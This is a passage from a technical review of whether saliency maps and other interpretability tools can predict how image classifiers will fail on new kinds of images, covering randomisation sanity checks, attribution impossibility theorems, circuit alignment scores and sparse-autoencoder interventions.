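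Earlier work had found similar failures. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025), which Mann and colleagues cite, reported that vision-language models often attend to the right region and still reason incorrectly about it. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested counting on altered versions of familiar things, such as a logo with four stripes instead of three. Models tended to give the usual number, and their average accuracy was about 17%. A model may attend to every stripe and still answer from memory, so a map that covers them all would not rule out this error.

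These experiments tested attention maps. A saliency map might give better warning of errors because it depends on the answer. However, in the radiology model Harrison.Rad 1.5, even the region that most affected the answer was right far more often than the answer was.

### Predictors from inside the network

If maps leave out how a network processes the regions they mark, the processing itself might provide a better warning of error. *LogitDynamics* (Beigelman and Freiman, 2026) applies this idea to individual errors by image classifiers. Its method tracks how the evidence for the classes changes across the layers of a vision transformer and uses those changes to predict whether the final answer is correct. Like a hidden-state probe, it needs only one run of the network.

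In *Inside-Out*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) aim to predict accuracy on a whole new kind of image from a network's circuits, which are the parts and connections that produce a particular behaviour. They derive two scores from these circuits, and neither requires labels for the new images. Dependency Depth Bias is for comparing models before one is deployed, and Circuit Shift Score is for monitoring a deployed model as the images it receives change.

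Both scores followed actual accuracy more closely than existing indicators did, by an average of 13.4% for Dependency Depth Bias and 34.1% for Circuit Shift Score. Those indicators include the model's confidence and accuracy-on-the-line, a rule of thumb which assumes that models that do better on familiar images also do better on new ones. The supplement to *Inside-Out* lists the tests for choosing a model, which covered changes of artistic style, hospital and camera location. People have often consulted saliency maps for these kinds of shift.

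Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, compare circuits across kinds of images, such as photos and sketches. They extract a circuit for each class from each kind and measure how similar two circuits are on a scale from 0 to 1. If $S_{ij}$ is the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in photos and the one for class $j$ in sketches, and there are $c$ classes, their Circuit Alignment Score is

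$$\mathrm{CAS} = \frac{1}{c}\sum_i S_{ii} - \frac{1}{c(c-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} S_{ij}$$

Suppose a classifier distinguishes dogs from cats. Its dog circuits in photos and sketches have a similarity of 0.8, and its cat circuits have a similarity of 0.6. The similarity between a dog circuit and a cat circuit is 0.3 in one direction and 0.1 in the other. The score is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. It would fall if the network recognised dogs differently in sketches than in photos, or if it processed sketched dogs the way it processes cats in photos.

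The researchers tested the score on 48 models, one for each combination of four network designs, four training methods and three kinds of regularisation. On PACS, a collection of photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the rank correlation between the score and the models' accuracy on a kind of image left out of training was 0.88. For CKA, SVCCA and RSA, three established measures that compare the networks' activations, it was 0.58, 0.23 and 0.14.

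Banerjee and colleagues argue that two networks can have activations that look the same even when they process an image differently and only one of them is robust. A saliency map could mislead for a similar reason, since the maps for two networks can highlight the same region even when the networks use it differently.

The paper also offers a proof that the score ranks models correctly if one averages it over enough kinds of images. For two models whose true average scores differ by $m$, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in that difference between kinds of images, the probability of ranking them in the wrong order by score after $M$ kinds is at most

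$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M m^2}$$

The guarantee is weak for a collection like PACS, which has only four kinds of images. With $M = 3$ and a difference as large as its standard deviation, the bound is one in three. The formula also covers only the ranking by score. To extend the result to accuracy, the proof assumes that a model with higher accuracy on new images always has a higher average score. Whether this is true is the main thing a user would want to know, and the support for it comes from experiments such as the one on PACS.

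The researchers say the score needs only the model's weights and no data from the new setting. But each circuit is specific to a particular kind of image, so comparing circuits still requires images of more than one kind. A hospital with X-rays from a single scanner might not have them.

Besides circuits, researchers have studied other possible warnings of error. In *Understanding Generalization through Decision Pattern Shift*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) look for the cause of failures in how a network's internal decision process changes between training and test images. *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) argues that reconstructing a network's mechanisms piece by piece, as circuit research does, rarely produces a signal that can predict failures in real use. It proposes markers like those in medicine, where a blood test can indicate a patient's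 risk before anyone understands the whole disease. The researchers look for these markers in the geometry of a network's representations, meaning how its internal descriptions of different images relate to one another, and test whether they predict the network's later performance.

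## Why one map fits different behaviour on new images

A saliency map can help predict a classifier's behaviour only if classifiers that will behave differently have different maps, and often they don't. Some attribution methods produce nearly the same map whatever the network has learned. Other methods produce maps that depend on what the network has learned, but these maps give only one number per location, and many different networks can produce the same numbers.

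### Replacing the network's weights with random numbers

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's learned weights with random numbers and recomputed its saliency maps. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so if a map hardly changes, it can't show what the trained network had learned. They started with the layer that produces the class scores and worked back towards the image, through 17 blocks of an Inception network trained on ImageNet. They also tested smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

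Randomizing a classifier's weights substantially changed its input gradients and Grad-CAM maps. Guided backpropagation maps stayed the same even when every weight was random, and so did maps from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps together. Either of these last two methods would produce much the same map for a classifier that relies on the wolf as for one that relies on the snow.

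In the integrated gradients map, the outline of the bird remained visible after several blocks had random weights, but the signs of the pixel values were scrambled. The rank correlation between the old and new values fell to about zero almost immediately, although the correlation between their absolute values stayed high. The outline remained because the method multiplies even random gradients by the difference between the photo and the baseline.

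A second test used networks that had memorised more than 95% of a set of shuffled training labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM again gave different maps than they did for networks trained on the correct labels, while guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of the digit.

The maps that changed least looked most like the output of an edge detector. Adebayo and colleagues explain this using a network with a single 3 by 3 filter. The gradient at a pixel depends only on the filter's weights and on which of the nine surrounding positions are active. In a plain area, all nine positions are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the map even if the filter is random.

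### Disputes over the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images could explain the failures. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it, and a correct map would then look the same for both. They put two photos side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the photo that belonged to a fixed group of five classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photos for a random one. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what the network has learned, at least when the task makes the difference visible.

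Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further problems with the test. First, pure noise passes easily, because two unrelated noise maps have almost no similarity. The test therefore favours methods with noisy maps, such as input gradients. Second, when only the upper layers have random weights, the lower layers work as before. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can use it, and a correct map should leave the lake dark both before and after the randomization.

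They then compared the methods by blurring the regions that each map ranked highest. Guided backpropagation had failed the randomisation test, but it was much better than input gradients or integrated gradients at identifying regions that affected the network's output.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test. One of their versions gives every layer random weights at once and measures how much more disordered the map becomes. If $\xi$ is the entropy of the map's values, $e$ the original map and $\hat{e}$ the new one, the score is

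$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

On this score, guided backpropagation ranked above input gradients and SmoothGrad, reversing the order from 2018. All ten methods tested changed to some degree, but none was consistently best, and a random map sometimes ranked slightly above Grad-CAM. The researchers also rated the reliability of both tests on a scale from 0 to 1. The original scored 0.52 to 0.69 and this version 0.55 to 0.74, so neither is a firm basis for ranking methods.

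Researchers still use the original test. *FedXCrop* (2026), which describes a crop disease classifier, applied it to 40 images of apple plants. The table shows the rank correlation between the maps before and after.

| Layers with random weights | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|
| Final classification layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Also the last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Also the four blocks before it | 0.29 | 0.32 |
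| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* attributes much of the SmoothGrad map to the structure of the image, independent of what the classifier learned. That doesn't fit the bottom row, where the correlation fell to 0.26 even though the image was the same. The SmoothGrad maps evidently depended on learned weights, mostly those in earlier layers. This is still a problem for forecasting, because two classifiers could share their early layers and use the same features to reach different answers. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), maps from the SplitLRP method had a correlation of about 1.00 after the last three feed-forward layers of a VGG16 received random weights.

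A method that clearly fails gives little information about the part of the network that did not affect its maps. Passing proves much less, because a method can pass both of the 2018 tests and still be useless for the task at hand (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks and found that pretraining made maps depend more on the learned weights but did not consistently bring them closer to the annotated regions.

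### The same pixels, different features

Suppose a method passes every test and marks exactly the pixels that a network used. The map still doesn't show what the network computed from them. Two pixels are enough to demonstrate this. Let $p$ be the brightness of one pixel and $q$ that of its neighbour, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One model responds to average brightness and the other to contrast:

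$$B = \frac{p+q}{2}, \qquad C = \frac{p-q}{2}$$

If $p$ is 0.8 and $q$ is 0, both models output 0.4. Each pixel's gradient has magnitude 0.5 in both models, so their maps of absolute gradients are identical. Integrated gradients with a black baseline give 0.4 to the first pixel and 0 to the second in both models. Occlusion with a black square gives the same result. But raising $q$ to 0.8 doubles the brightness model's output to 0.8 and reduces the contrast model's to 0.

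The sign of the gradient would show the difference here, but in a real network thousands of such calculations overlap in one area. The blue of a bird's wing, its dark bars and its outline all occupy the same pixels, so a map that is bright on the wing fits a classifier that relies on any one of them. A classifier that relies on the blue will probably do poorly on a black-and-white photo, one that relies on the bars on a blurred photo, and one that relies on the outline on a photo of a folded wing.

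### The theorem about complete and linear methods

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that complete and linear attribution methods have this problem even when a model depends on a single number. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

Completeness is the property that makes integrated gradients add up to the full change in output. The baseline $\mu$ may now also be a collection of images, whose outputs are averaged:

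$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x) = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X\sim\mu} f(X)$$

Here $\Phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, the value the method assigns to that feature of the input $x$. A method is linear if, whenever $f(x) = \sum_j f_j(x_j)$, the attribution of feature $j$ is the same as if $f_j$ were the entire model.

For an example, take one feature with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, and compare two models:

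$$f(x) = x, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 2x & \text{if } x \le 0.75\\ 1.5 - 2(x-0.75) & \text{if } x > 0.75\end{cases}$$

Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 1 in both. If the input rises to 1.1, the output of $f$ rises to 1.1, but the output of $g$ falls to 0.8. One therefore cannot tell from the positive attribution whether increasing the feature would raise the score.

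Models that behave the same near an input can also get different attributions. For example, $h(x) = \max(x, 0.5)$ behaves exactly like $f$ near the input, but its attribution is only 0.5 because its output at the baseline is 0.5.

The general proof builds such models to order:

1. Choose any behaviour near the input, such as rising or falling, and any attribution $\phi$.
2. Take a model that depends only on feature $j$ and behaves as chosen within a small interval around the input.
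3. Outside that interval, bend the model until its average output over the baseline is $f(x) - \phi$. Straight segments are enough, and ordinary neural networks can reproduce them.
4. By linearity, the other features don't affect the attribution of feature $j$. By completeness, it equals $f(x)$ minus the baseline average, which is $\phi$.

Any attribution is therefore compatible with any behaviour near the input. Suppose a rule uses only attributions to detect models whose output falls. For every such model, there is another with the same attribution whose output rises, and the rule must give the same answer for both. In the worst case, its rate of correct detections can't exceed its rate of false alarms, so it does no better than guessing. The two goldfinch classifiers with equal integrated gradients are a small example.

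### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers only complete methods, so it doesn't apply to the input gradient. In the example, the gradient at 1 is 1 for $f$ and −2 for $g$, which correctly predicts the direction of both changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient can always detect whether a model is sensitive to a feature if the change is small enough. Covering an ear or replacing a sofa with snow is a large change, so this result is little help there. Grad-CAM and occlusion also fall outside the theorem, so it isn't evidence for or against them.

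The proof also assumes that the model could be almost any function made of straight segments. If we knew that it was a straight line, the attribution would reveal its slope exactly. For other restricted classes, the result can depend on the baseline. Suppose we know that a model has the form $ax^2 - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. At an input of 1, the attribution has the wrong sign about 31% of the time if the baseline is −0.8 and 0.8 in equal parts, but only about 2% of the time if it is 0.8 alone. (The paper gives an error rate of at least 25% for curves of this kind, which evidently requires baseline values that average zero.)

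Trained networks might also be more regular than the theorem allows for. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attributions to predict how the output would respond when one feature changed by up to 10% of its range. On the three image datasets, integrated gradients, SHAP, input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME all performed close to chance. The features in those datasets were single pixels, though, and people read saliency maps for regions such as a face. The methods might do better on regions, although the theorem also extends to groups of features.

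Querying the model directly avoids the problem. Suppose a model's output can't change faster than a pixel's value does, and that some change of up to 0.05 in the pixel shifts the output by at least 0.01. The output must then differ from the original over at least a fifth of that range. Testing eleven random values of the pixel will reveal this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows quickly with the number of features, and the researchers estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels changed together. But testing one particular edit, such as removing a watermark, takes only one run on the edited image.

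### When the object and its background always appear together

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a different limit, which concerns retraining. They ask for a ranking of features by importance that is faithful, stable and complete. Faithful means that the order matches how much the model relies on each feature. Stable means that the order stays the same when someone retrains the model from another random starting point. "Complete" has a new meaning here: the ranking must decide between every two features and may not declare a tie. (The paper describes the earlier theorem as showing that completeness and linearity can't coexist, which is wrong, since integrated gradients has both properties.)

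If two features are strongly correlated, training can produce one good model that relies more on the first and another that relies more on the second. A faithful ranking must put the first feature on top for one model and the second on top for the other. But a stable ranking must give the same order for both models, so no ranking without ties can be both faithful and stable. The researchers also checked this proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

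The main examples are tables of data, not photos. In a lending model, the most important factor may switch between income and debt relative to income from one training run to the next. Rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of 77 public datasets. The proposed remedy, averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, makes the ranking stable but produces ties between interchangeable features.

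An object and its usual background can be correlated in the same way. If every ship in a training set is on water, one training run might produce a network that relies mainly on the ship, and another a network that relies mainly on the water. Both would do well on ordinary test photos, but probably only the second would misclassify a ship in a dry dock. Faithful maps are still useful under the theorem, because they would distinguish the two networks. But the theorem does mean that a map of one network is poor evidence about the next version, even if the developer changes only the random starting point. Averaging the maps of many networks would mark both the ship and the water, which describes the training data well but doesn't show which network will fail.

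This argument only partly extends to photos. Ships and water are not interchangeable as two columns of a table can be, and training might lead networks to rely on the same one every time. In the noise tests, most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, so the ranking could be stable, at least for networks trained in the same way. A few training photos of ships on land would also weaken the correlation between ships and water, making the network more likely to rely on the ship.

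### Changing a named feature inside the network

If the problem is that a map marks a place instead of a feature, one alternative is to find the feature inside the network and change it. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, did this with two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that rewrites each patch's list of activations $x$ as a much longer list $z$, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds the original:

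$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises non-zero entries. For CLIP, the longer list had 24,576 entries. The hope is that each entry stands for one thing a person can name. To test an entry, the researchers proceed as follows:

1. Select some patches of a photo, such as a bird's wing.
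2. Find the entries that are most active there, and look at other photos that activate them strongly.
3. Name what those photos have in common, such as blue feathers.
4. Change that entry, rebuild the activations, and add back whatever the autoencoder had failed to reproduce.
5. Run the rest of the network and compare the answers.

Adding back the missing part keeps the intervention narrow. If only entry $k$ changes, from $z_k$ to $z'_k$, the new activations are

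$$x' = x + (z'_k - z_k)\,d_k$$

where $d_k$ is column $k$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The activations move in one direction, and everything else stays as it was.

A classifier built on CLIP recognised a blue jay in one photo. When the researchers suppressed the entry for blue feathers, the answer changed to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. A saliency map could have marked the wing, but this experiment also indicates that the wing's blue colour mattered. In another test, they suppressed an entry for sand in DINOv2 while a simple classifier labelled every patch of a scene. The labels for the sandy patches changed to "earth, ground" and "water", while those for the other patches hardly changed.

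The evidence consists of selected examples, and Stevens and colleagues acknowledge that finding a suitable entry still takes a manual search. The names people give to entries can also be wrong. One DINOv2 entry responded to images of Brazil, but the ImageNet photos that activated it most showed lamps. Someone who had seen only the Brazilian images would have misnamed the entry and might have made a wrong prediction about new photos.

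Suppressing an entry is also different from changing the bird. The blue jay result suggests that the classifier would mistake a blue jay in a black-and-white photo for a nutcracker, but removing the colour could also affect many other entries.
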